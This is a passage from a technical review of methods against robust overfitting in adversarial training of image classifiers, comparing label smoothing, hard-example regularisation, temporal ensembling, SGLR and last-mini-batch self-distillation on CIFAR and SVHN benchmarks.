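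Dong, Liu and Shang (2022), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, made the argument precise. They assume that every image has a true distribution over the classes. If the perturbed version of a cat photograph deserves 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", then labelling all such images "cat" is wrong for one in ten of them. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels in a perturbed training set:

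$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{h_{\min}}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,h_{\max} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\rho}}$$

Here q is the average true probability of the labelled class on clean images, L limits how fast that probability changes as the image changes, and h_min and h_max are the limits of its curvature. The bound holds with probability 1 − ρ for N training images. With N = 50,000 and ρ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.006. When the perturbation limit ε is small, the bound grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the data. If every clean image is unambiguous (q = 1), the bound is never positive.

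The theorem assumes that the attack takes a single gradient step and uses the true probabilities, which nobody knows. It also assumes that the true class's probability curves upwards in every direction around each image, which is impossible where that probability peaks. A second theorem replaces the true probabilities with those of an adversarially trained network and adds a bound on the network's error. With ten classes and 95% confidence, one term of that bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless the training images fall into clusters averaging more than 18 images. Different photographs usually differ by much more than the perturbation limit of 8/255 in at least one pixel, so such clusters would have to be far wider than that limit, and another term of the bound grows with their width. The theorems give a reason to expect label noise but no usable estimate of how much.

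The experiments by Dong, Liu and Shang are more persuasive. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. With a large perturbation limit such as 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the unperturbed images, or on images with Gaussian noise strong enough to give a comparable test error. Because the perturbations never changed, the overfitting cannot be explained by the attack and the network adapting to each other. The experiment does not show whether the perturbed images should have different labels or just contain patterns that networks associate with other classes.

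Very long training gave further indirect evidence of label noise in adversarial training. With a fixed learning rate, the robust test error of a wide network rose as usual but began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In ordinary training, this second fall often appears only when many labels are wrong.

If unsuitable labels cause the decline, better labels should prevent it. Dong, Liu and Shang trained a teacher adversarially, softened its predictions on attacked images with a temperature T, and mixed them with the one-hot labels. They chose the T and mixing weight α that gave the lowest cross-entropy on held-out attacked images. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

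| Dataset | Target | T | α | Best epoch | Last epoch | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | – | 0 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft, usual settings | 2 | 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft, fitted settings | 1.47 | 0.8 | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | – | 0 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft, usual settings | 2 | 0.5 | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
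| CIFAR-100 | Soft, fitted settings | 1.53 | 0.83 | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |

The fitted targets almost eliminated the decline, but they raised accuracy at the best epoch on CIFAR-10 by only 1.7 points. Early stopping would therefore provide most of the gain at the last epoch. The perturbed held-out images also keep the labels of their clean versions, so the procedure fits the targets to the dataset's labels, not to an independent judgement of the perturbed images.

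Dong, Liu and Shang also give a reason to keep some of the one-hot label in the target. They prove that a suitable temperature brings the teacher's prediction closer to the true distribution when the teacher classifies the attacked image correctly. When the teacher misclassifies the image, mixing in the one-hot label can help if one class has a true probability of at least one half.

### The part played by hard images

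The label-mismatch argument implies that a minority of images causes most of the harm. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* by ranking the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Robust test accuracy began to fall at the first cut in the learning rate, just as the network started to fit attacked versions of the hardest 10,000 images. The network's accuracy on the easiest 10,000 hardly changed.

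They then removed images partway through training. Without the hardest 10,000, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead reduced robust accuracy to 49.71%.

The labels of the hard images are informative until an attack perturbs the images, as the label-mismatch argument predicts. Ordinary training on only the hardest 10,000 images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the easiest 10,000. With adversarial training, the easy images gave 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy, while the hard ones gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, the latter below the 10% expected from random guessing. When Lee and colleagues gave the hardest 5,000 images random labels, robust accuracy stayed about the same as with the correct labels.

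Removing images wastes data, and removing more than about a fifth reduced the benefit. Lee and colleagues instead smoothed each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, which they measured up to epoch 90. The easiest image kept its one-hot label. For comparison, they also smoothed all labels equally, by the same average amount. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under A³, a strong adaptive attack.

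| Dataset | One-hot labels | Hardest 10% removed | Equal smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, equal smoothing barely helped. It helped more in tests by Dong and colleagues, raising the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 49.02%. Accuracy still fell 4.63 points from its best value by the last epoch, compared with 5.90 points for one-hot labels. Three methods that take their targets from network predictions, including temporal ensembling, kept this drop below one point.

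Like ordinary label smoothing, smoothing by difficulty treats all wrong classes alike. In a 200-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10, it still reached 53.98%, while the three methods based on network predictions reached between 52.84% and 53.49%. The gaps are small and the methods differ in other ways, but the results suggest that how much each label is softened matters more than how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

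A previous-epoch teacher also softens the labels of hard images more, because the network is less certain about them. However, Lee and colleagues fixed their difficulty scores before the learning rate fell, while the previous-epoch teacher changes with the student. Once the student has memorised a hard image, the next teacher is confident about it and the target moves back towards the one-hot label.

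Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard images reduces robust accuracy for a linear classifier with two classes, but their proof assumes much of the conclusion. In their model, hard images have no feature that survives an attack on new images, only fragile features and one that lets the classifier memorise them. Real images do not divide so neatly into those with robust features and those without, which is why removing too many hard ones does harm.

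### Whether overconfidence is a cause or a symptom

In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) attribute poor robust generalization to overconfidence itself. They compared the networks from the best and last epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On attacked training images, the last network assigned almost all its predictions to the true class, while the best network spread them more widely. The best network also made more similar predictions on training and test images.

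To measure this they defined adversarial certainty, the variance of a network's m logits on an attacked image, averaged over all images:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(z_k-\bar z)^2$$

Scaling down a trained network's logits reduces its confidence but cannot make it more robust. For example, halving logits of 6, 2 and 0 reduces their variance from about 6.2 to about 1.6, but the predicted class stays the same, so every perturbation that fooled the network before still does. If overconfidence reduces robustness, it must do so during training, by changing the adversarial examples or the weight updates.

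In Zhang, Backes and Zhang's method, DAC, each training step first moves the weights in the direction that reduces adversarial certainty. It then generates new adversarial examples with the adjusted weights and performs the usual update on them. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DAC raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.71% to 48.20% at the best epoch and from 39.66% to 42.78% at the last. The drop between the two epochs shrank only from 6.05 to 5.42 points, so most of the robust overfitting remained. On a larger network, WideResNet-34, the drop shrank from 6.10 to 3.58 points.

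These gains show that the intervention helps, but it changes several things at once. Smaller logits produce less certain adversarial examples and also enlarge the loss gradient on images that the network had already fitted. Either effect could improve robustness. Two other methods that improve robustness, one of which perturbs the weights during training, also reduced adversarial certainty, although neither was designed to. This is consistent with overconfidence causing poor robustness, but also with overconfidence being a symptom that lessens when something else improves.

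In another test, Zhang, Backes and Zhang trained the network from the last epoch of ordinary adversarial training for one more epoch with DAC, varying the size of the certainty-reducing step from 0.1 to 2.0. Larger steps always lowered certainty, but robust accuracy rose only up to a step size of about 1.3 and then fell, so lower certainty does not always bring more robustness. When they started from the best epoch instead, the gains were smaller, but robust accuracy did not decline at step sizes up to 2.0.

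Their theorem also leaves open whether lower certainty causes robustness or only accompanies it. It covers a two-class linear classifier with one adjustable weight, after one gradient step. Within some range, training on less certain adversarial examples makes this classifier more robust. But the examples become less certain only because the perturbation grows, so stronger attacks could equally explain the improvement.

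The comparison by Lee and colleagues comes closest to separating the two. Equal smoothing and smoothing by difficulty soften the labels by the same average amount, yet their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differs by two points. Lowering the average confidence of the targets is therefore not enough; it also matters which images receive the softer labels. Removing hard images also improved robustness, although the remaining images kept their one-hot labels. Both results suggest that high confidence on hard images is mainly a sign that the network has memorised them.

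This comparison does not settle the question, because it controls for the softness of the targets but not for the confidence of the trained networks. A stricter test would be to train one network on soft targets matched to each image's difficulty and another on targets with the same degrees of softness shuffled among the images, then compare the two networks' robust accuracy and confidence on attacked test images.

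### Features that several classes share

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang argue that one-hot labels eventually make a network discard features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps the network distinguish a car from a frog, but it also raises the logit for "truck". Early in training, using wheels reduces the loss because they rule out most classes. Later, the remaining loss on a car image comes largely from the probability of "truck", and the network can reduce it by relying on features that only cars have. A soft target that gives "truck" some probability weakens the pressure to discard wheel features.

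To measure the effect, Wei, Guo and Wang calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to a class's logit on attacked test images of that class. This gives one list of contributions, $A_i$, for each class i. They then added up the positive cosine similarities between the lists of different classes:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\ne j}\max\!\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\,0\right)$$

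With ten classes, this class attribution similarity (CAS) ranges from 0 to 90. Scaling up all the logits does not change it, so a fall in CAS does not simply reflect rising confidence. The table shows CAS and robust accuracy for networks they trained on CIFAR-10.

| Stage of training | CAS, ε = 8/255 | CAS, ε = 12/255 | CAS, ε = 16/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 12/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
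| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Best epoch | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Last epoch | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

CAS rises until the best epoch and then falls. It hardly changed between the best and last epochs at ε = 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, or when the network learned from a teacher's soft targets. After catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, CAS dropped to 2.1. The pattern also appeared on other datasets and in a vision transformer.

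The table also shows that CAS does not determine robustness, since at every ε the last network has a lower CAS but higher robust accuracy than the network at epoch 10. Wei, Guo and Wang did not hold CAS constant while changing the labels, so the loss of shared features could be a result of memorisation rather than a separate cause of the decline. The success of smoothing by difficulty also counts against a strong version of the argument, because this smoothing gives "frog" and "truck" equal shares of a car's target.

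Their theoretical model makes the mechanism easier to examine. It has three classes. Each class has a feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier is linear, with a weight w₁ for all the class-specific features and w₂ for all the shared ones. It trains on the margin, the gap between the true logit and the highest wrong one, and not on cross-entropy. Under attack, the average margin works out as

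$$w_1\,(\mu-2\epsilon) \;+\; w_2\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}-2\epsilon\right)$$

A feature that the true class shares with one wrong class helps distinguish it only from the other wrong class. The weaker of the true class's two shared features therefore determines the margin, which is why the second bracket is smaller by σ/√π. When training penalizes large weights, a weight goes to zero if its bracket is negative. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the classifier drops the shared features at ε ≈ 0.36 but keeps the class-specific ones up to ε = 0.5. Wei, Guo and Wang prove that label smoothing raises the threshold for dropping shared features, because the smoothed loss rewards higher logits for the wrong classes.

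They also prove that a larger w₂, up to the size of w₁, makes the true class more likely to beat a given wrong class under attack. But to classify an image correctly, the true class must beat both wrong classes at once. A small w₂ raises the probability of this when the second bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. So in this model, training drops the shared features only when a small weight on them no longer improves overall accuracy. The model explains why an attack affects shared features more, but not why losing them would reduce robust accuracy. It also describes only the end point of training. Because its smoothing is uniform, it cannot show any advantage of a teacher's predictions over plain label smoothing.

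### Theory of self-distillation without attacks

Other proofs cover self-distillation in general. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies regression with squared loss, where a model trains repeatedly on its own predictions. Each round finds the smoothest function that fits the current targets within a fixed error tolerance, and that function's predictions become the targets for the next round. Later rounds don't use the original labels, so the mixing weight is α = 1.

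The solution is a sum of basis functions, simple patterns that together make up the fitted curve. Each round multiplies the contribution of pattern k by

$$\frac{d_k}{d_k+c}$$

where $d_k$ is larger for smoother patterns and c is the strength of the regularisation, the preference for smooth functions. With c = 0.1, a smooth pattern with d = 1 keeps 91% of its size in each round and a rougher one with d = 0.1 keeps 50%. After three rounds, 75% of the smooth pattern remains but only 12.5% of the rough one. In the full model c also increases from round to round, which speeds up the shrinkage.

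Early rounds of self-distillation can remove patterns that come mostly from noise, but later rounds also remove useful patterns. Eventually the targets become so small that a function equal to zero everywhere fits them within the tolerance. When Mobahi and colleagues ran chains of more than ten rounds with ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy first rose and then fell. They saw similar behaviour with cross-entropy, which their proof does not cover.

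Self-distillation from the previous epoch differs because the one-hot label stays in the target. If c is constant and each round trains on this mixed target, the factors for repeated rounds settle at

$$\frac{d_k}{d_k + c/(1-\alpha)}$$

This is the result of a single ordinary fit with regularisation 1/(1−α) times as strong. With α = 0.8 it is five times as strong, so the smooth pattern in the example keeps 67% of its size and the rough one 17%, however many rounds follow. A mixed target with constant c therefore avoids the collapse, but it also has no special advantage over ordinary regularisation. In adversarial training, Rice and colleagues found that explicit penalties on the weights did no better than early stopping, so stronger regularisation alone may not explain the gains from self-distillation. However, a penalty on weights differs from a preference for smooth functions.

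The previous-epoch method also replaces its teacher without solving any round completely, so 200 epochs do not correspond to 200 rounds in the proof.

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, added noisy labels and allowed any mixing weight. They analysed linear regression with a teacher that finishes training first and a student that trains once. A larger α reduces the student's variance, the part of its error due to random noise in the labels. But it increases the bias, the systematic error from shrinking the solution too much. With only one input direction, their formula for the best mixing weight reduces to

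$$\alpha^* = \frac{(1+c)\,(v-s)}{c\,v+s}$$

where v is the noise variance divided by the regularisation strength, s is the square of the true coefficient, and c is the regularisation strength relative to the spread of the data. Take c = 1 and s = 1. The best α is 0 at v = 1, 0.67 at v = 2 and 1.33 at v = 5. A value above 1 pushes the student away from the given labels, and at v below 1 the best value is negative, so any positive α makes the student worse.

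Experiments with cross-entropy showed the same trend. Das and Sanghavi trained only a final layer on top of a fixed network and used the teacher's predictions alone as targets. The student did no better than the teacher when the labels were correct, but its advantage grew with the share of corrupted labels. If perturbation makes labels noisy, then by the same reasoning α should be larger when the perturbation limit is larger. However, the noise in the proof is random and independent of the image, while an attack does most damage to images near a class boundary.

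Das and Sanghavi also proved that, for logistic regression with two classes, the student is more accurate than the teacher over a range of label corruption. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) treats repeated rounds as label averaging. In its analysis, more rounds widen the range of corruption over which the student can classify every training example correctly, because averaging makes the true class the most probable one again. The problem is different in adversarial training, where the one-hot label usually still gives the right class and only its certainty is in doubt.

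These results with noisy labels all depend on the teacher's predictions being less noisy than the labels. A separately trained teacher can meet this condition throughout the student's training if its own training stopped before it memorised the labels. A previous-epoch teacher meets it only until the network memorises them.

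## Taking the targets from stored predictions

When a network memorises a label, a target that averages the network's predictions over many epochs shifts towards that label more slowly than one that copies the latest prediction. Dong and colleagues applied such an average to adversarial training using temporal ensembling, a technique from learning with few labels. It stores one probability distribution over the classes for every training image.

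### The stored average and the penalty

Once per epoch, the training program updates the stored prediction s for image x:

$$s \leftarrow \eta\,s + (1-\eta)\,f_\theta(x)$$

Here η is the momentum, the share of the old value that survives each update, and has nothing to do with the attack's step size. The new prediction comes from the clean image. If s starts at zero, its entries add up to only 0.1 after one update with η = 0.9, so the program divides s by its sum to get a proper distribution ŝ. The loss then penalises the distance between ŝ and the prediction on the adversarial example x′:

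$$H\big(y,\,f_\theta(x')\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x')-\hat s\,\big\|_2^2$$

Dong and colleagues set η = 0.9 and raised w to 30 along a Gaussian curve that starts near zero, so the one-hot label dominates early in training.

A weight of 30 is large. Suppose there are two classes, the student gives the true class probability p, and the stored prediction gives it q. The one-hot term and the penalty then balance where

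$$p - q = \frac{1}{4wp}$$

For q = 0.60 and w = 30, this gives p ≈ 0.614, so the penalty holds the student almost exactly at its past average. A mixed target would need a mixing weight of α ≈ 0.97 to do the same. The result depends on how the code computes the penalty, because PyTorch's built-in squared-error function averages over classes as well as images. On CIFAR-10, that divides the penalty by ten. The effective weight is then 3, and p rises to about 0.72, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.71.

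### What the momentum trades

With η = 0, the stored prediction is the one from the previous epoch, so the teacher is the same as in PS-KD. The loss still differs, because it uses a squared distance and a weight w instead of cross-entropy and α. With η = 0.9, the last epoch contributes 10% of the average, the one before it 9%, the next 8.1%, and so on. The average age of a prediction is 1/(1−η), or ten epochs.

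| η | Share from the last epoch | Average age in epochs | Random variance that remains | Share from before a learning-rate cut, ten epochs later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 5% | 35% |

The fourth column assumes that predictions fluctuate independently from epoch to epoch. Random crops cause some of this fluctuation. Averaging cancels much of it, whereas η = 0 keeps all of it. However, averaging also keeps older predictions in the target, as the last column shows. Accuracy jumps when the learning rate falls, but ten epochs later a third of the averaged target still comes from the less accurate network before the drop.

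A longer memory also slows the rise in confidence. In the two-class example, the student's probability for the true class settles slightly above the stored one, which then rises towards it. With η = 0, the stored probability catches up within one epoch, and the student's probability rises from 0.60 to nearly 1 in about 40 epochs. With η = 0.9, this takes about 400 epochs, twice the length of a typical run. The calculation assumes that the student reaches the balance point every epoch and makes the same prediction on the clean and the attacked image. Neither is quite true, so the epoch counts are only illustrative, but the tenfold difference follows from the average age.

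Both settings need the same storage. However, the average requires stored predictions, because a single copy of the network cannot reproduce it. The average therefore cannot be used for machine translation, where Kim and colleagues had to keep a copy of the network instead of its predictions.

### Results at the best and last epochs

Dong and colleagues compared temporal ensembling with several other methods, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

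| Method | Clean accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | 83.75% | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 82.68% | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.84% | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |

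At the end of training, temporal ensembling is 7.8 points ahead of PGD-AT in robust accuracy. Early stopping alone would recover 5.9 of those points by returning PGD-AT to its best epoch, where its robust accuracy is 47.74%. When both methods are compared at their best epochs, temporal ensembling is 2.9 points ahead, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower. Temporal ensembling trained to the end would still be 1.9 points ahead of early-stopped PGD-AT in robust accuracy.

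These figures come from single runs. Over three runs, the gain at the best epoch averaged 2.5 points, from 47.85% to 50.37%, with standard deviations of about 0.2. With TRADES, the gain was only 0.5 points, from 48.86% to 49.40%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few runs.

Dong and colleagues chose the best epoch by its accuracy on the test set under a 10-step attack, which inflates every "best" figure. The bias is probably small, because Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points when they used held-out images to choose the epoch instead. It can't explain a gain of 2.5 points, but it could affect a ranking that depends on tenths of a point.

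The last three methods in the table differ by less than 0.4 points at their best epochs, so the table does not establish which is the most robust. All three take their targets from network predictions. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces each label with a running average of the network's predictions. Distillation with weight averaging needs two separately trained teachers and averages the student's weights. Its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher than that of temporal ensembling. Label smoothing did clearly worse, especially at the last epoch. The comparison therefore supports targets based on predictions, but gives no reason to prefer a ten-epoch average.

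*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* repeats the test with five runs per method, again using the test set to choose the best epoch. The table shows its AutoAttack results beside the original ones. The original CIFAR-10 row averages three runs, and the original SVHN row comes from a single run.

| Dataset | Experiment | PGD-AT, best | PGD-AT, last | Temporal ensembling, best | Temporal ensembling, last |
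| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 47.85% | 41.62% | 50.37% | 49.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Repeat | 48.04% | 42.64% | 49.99% | 48.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Repeat | 25.05% | 19.97% | 26.19% | 25.10% |
| SVHN | Original | 46.61% | 38.24% | 51.44% | 50.61% |
| SVHN | Repeat | 45.59% | 39.97% | 45.81% | 39.65% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 held up but was smaller, at 2.0 points, and the gain on CIFAR-100 was 1.1 points. On SVHN, the original gain of 4.8 points disappeared, and the late decline returned in full. According to the repeat study, the penalty became active too late on SVHN, near the first cut in the learning rate, when the network had already fitted the training images with high confidence. Dong and colleagues had trained on SVHN with a smoothly falling learning rate. Using the method on a new dataset therefore requires finding out when robust accuracy on held-out images stops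 following robust training accuracy, and having the penalty active by then.

The benefit also depends on the size of the network. Under a 10-step attack on CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy between the best and last epochs from 5.5 to 0.8 points on VGG-16, but only from 6.3 to 2.7 points on a wide ResNet.

Measurements during the repeat suggest that the penalty works as intended. In plain PGD-AT, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 rose to more than 40% after the first learning-rate cut. With temporal ensembling, the network's average confidence on such images began to fall at epoch 90, when the penalty took effect. Combining temporal ensembling with a method that perturbs the weights raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 50.43% to 50.67%, so the gains from the two methods are not additive.

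The repeat also recovers the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding a second training example for each image, taken from the point in the attack where the network first misclassifies the image. With temporal ensembling, this raised clean accuracy at the best epoch from 82.11% to 83.99%, while AutoAttack accuracy changed little, from 49.99% to 50.17%.

### Self-guided label refinement

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, mixed a running average directly into the label, as PS-KD does with the previous epoch's prediction. Their method, self-guided label refinement (SGLR), averages predictions on both the clean and the attacked image:

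$$s \leftarrow \eta\,s+(1-\eta)\big[\lambda f_\theta(x)+(1-\lambda)f_\theta(x')\big], \qquad \tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,s$$

The parameter λ controls the balance between the two images, and a smaller λ usually gives a softer target. Yu and colleagues write r for the mixing weight and α for the momentum, notation that is easy to confuse with that of PS-KD.

The predictions used as targets are averaged over time because PGD-AT becomes less well calibrated as it trains. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on attacked test images was 0.18 at the best epoch and 0.43 at the last, so predictions from the middle of training better indicate how certain a label should be.

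The paper's printed algorithm does not match these equations. Its last step computes the loss between the prediction on the clean image and the running average, without the label or the adversarial example. The equations are the better guide for an implementation, because training with a loss computed only on clean images is not adversarial training.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255.

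| Dataset | Base method | Base, best | Base, last | With SGLR, best | With SGLR, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 47.7% | 40.2% | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.0% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 22.7% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.6% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 26.4% |

On CIFAR-10, SGLR raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT by 10.0 points at the last epoch and 3.5 at the best. It also raised clean accuracy at the best epoch from 80.7% to 82.9%, whereas temporal ensembling had lowered it. But the baseline is weak, since Dong and colleagues got 83.75% clean accuracy from PGD-AT with the same kind of network. The CIFAR-100 baseline is weak too. PGD-AT reached 25.05% in the repeat of temporal ensembling, and against that figure SGLR's gain would be about 2.4 points instead of 4.8.

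SGLR's lead over temporal ensembling on CIFAR-10, 51.2% against 50.6%, is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues probably copied the temporal ensembling results from Dong and colleagues without training the networks again. Their figures match after rounding, including a column labelled as a 20-step attack that was a 10-step attack in the original. Results for the same method can differ between papers by more than SGLR's lead. Distillation with weight averaging has a best AutoAttack accuracy of 49.3% in one paper and 50.4% in the other.

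The test of the mixing weight is more useful to an implementer, because it compares settings within one experiment on CIFAR-10.

| α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82.4% | 43.7% |
| 0.2 | 83.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.4 | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 78.5% | 52.7% |
| 0.8 | 69.1% | 48.3% |

An α of 0.8, the best value for PS-KD on CIFAR-100, lowered clean accuracy by 13 points here. Temporal ensembling constrains the student about as strongly without such a loss, probably because of when the constraint begins. PS-KD and temporal ensembling both start with almost no weight on past predictions, whereas a large α from the first epoch trains the network mostly on its own early mistakes. Using a previous-epoch teacher in adversarial training would carry the same risk, so an implementer who wants a constant α should first try a value near 0.2.

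SGLR's effect on calibration depends on the attack. It lowered ECE at the last epoch from 0.43 to 0.10 on images attacked with PGD, but raised ECE at the best epoch from 0.07 to 0.20 under Square, which uses no gradients. Square usually fools fewer images than PGD, so the network may be underconfident on them, though ECE alone cannot confirm this. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model is still not well calibrated.

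Training on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 40% of the images gives more direct evidence about memorisation. Training accuracy approached 100% with one-hot labels, so the network had memorised the random labels, but with SGLR it did not exceed 60%, the share of images that kept their original labels.

### The argument from information theory

Yu and colleagues explain these results by how much the weights store about the labels. They split the expected loss on perturbed images as follows:

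$$H(y'\,|\,x') \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y'|x')\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big) \;-\; I(\theta;\,y'\,|\,x')$$

H(y′|x′) is the uncertainty about the right label that remains given the perturbed image. The KL term measures how far the network's prediction is from the true distribution. I(θ; y′|x′) is the information about the training labels that the weights contain beyond what the images reveal. This term has a minus sign, so a network can lower its loss by memorising labels as well as by predicting better. If perturbation makes some labels unsuitable, the network can fit those labels only by memorising them.

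Nobody can compute I directly for a large network, so Yu and colleagues estimated an upper bound for it under Gaussian assumptions. The estimate rose after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust overfitting began. The size of the loss gradient also grew from then until the end of training, as it does in ordinary training with many wrong labels. Both observations fit the explanation, but a rise in the upper bound does not prove that I itself rose.

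Their theorem is that, for some mixing proportion, blending the labels with the uniform distribution reduces I, up to a constant. This is close to obvious, since completely uniform labels leave nothing to memorise. It also describes label smoothing, which still lost 3.9 points between the best and last epochs in their comparison, so the theorem cannot explain why a network's own predictions make better targets.

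A further result connects SGLR with an existing loss for noisy labels, but it replaces the running average with the network's current prediction p. The loss then becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y,p)+\alpha\,H(p)$$

Both terms are smallest when the network is certain of the labelled class, so this version does nothing to discourage overconfidence. The softening comes only from the past predictions, which the simplification removes.

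### Distillation from the last mini-batch

Stored predictions can also be much more recent than the previous epoch. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Distillation from the Last Mini-Batch for Consistency Regularization*, used predictions from one weight update earlier. In their method, DLB, half of each batch repeats the images that were new in the previous batch, and the other half is new. The program saves the network's logits for the new half. At the next update, the loss adds a KL term that draws the new predictions for those images towards the saved ones, at a temperature of 3.

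The program only has to keep the logits for half a batch, which take up about 26 kilobytes for 64 images and 100 classes. Every image now goes through the network twice in a row, so Shen and colleagues halved the number of epochs to keep the total computation the same.

The table compares DLB with other methods, including PS-KD, on unperturbed CIFAR-100 images. It shows the test error, averaged over three runs. The fourth column gives the error for training that repeats half of each batch but leaves out the distillation term.

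| Network | One-hot | PS-KD | Repeated images only | DLB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 26.37% | 25.95% | 25.45% | 23.88% |
| VGG-19 | 27.16% | 26.36% | 25.73% | 24.53% |
| ResNet-32 | 28.26% | 27.49% | 28.01% | 26.00% |
| ResNet-110 | 23.64% | 22.85% | 22.65% | 21.82% |
| WRN20-8 | 22.42% | 21.26% | 21.18% | 20.79% |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 28.31% | 28.48% | 28.30% | 27.48% |

DLB had a lower error than PS-KD on all six networks. Part of this advantage comes from the repeated images, though Shen and colleagues credit the fresher teacher. Repeating the images without any distillation already gave a lower average error than PS-KD on five of the six networks, though sometimes by a negligible margin. Adding the distillation term lowered the error by a further 0.4 to 2.0 points.

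A teacher that is one update old mainly limits sudden changes in the student's predictions. The previous update trained the network on these images, and the KL term pulls its predictions for them partway back to what they were before that update. Such a teacher should do little against confidence that builds up over many epochs, because its own confidence rises along with the student's. Even so, DLB improved CIFAR-100 accuracy more when more labels were wrong, by 2.4 points with 10% random labels and by 4.4 points with 60%.

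Shen and colleagues did not train on adversarial examples. The method would suit PGD-AT because attacks on the same image one update apart should produce similar perturbations, so the saved prediction would be for nearly the same input. Keeping the total compute constant would still require halving the number of epochs, because each repeated image needs a new attack.

### No direct test of the previous-epoch teacher

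No known paper tests the plain previous-epoch teacher in adversarial training, although one about another method may include it as a baseline. Two similar methods distil without using predictions from the previous epoch. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) cites both PS-KD and DLB, but distils from original to adversarial samples within the same batch. The distillation term in *Learn from the Past* (2023) compares a second model's outputs on the clean and the attacked image.

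The evidence for the previous-epoch teacher therefore comes from methods that differ from it in at least one important way. PS-KD uses the same teacher without an adversarial attack. Temporal ensembling includes the attack, but it draws on past predictions over a span ten times as long. A reasonable guess is that the previous-epoch teacher would match the repeat experiment's gain of 1 to 2 points over early stopping on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but nobody has measured this.

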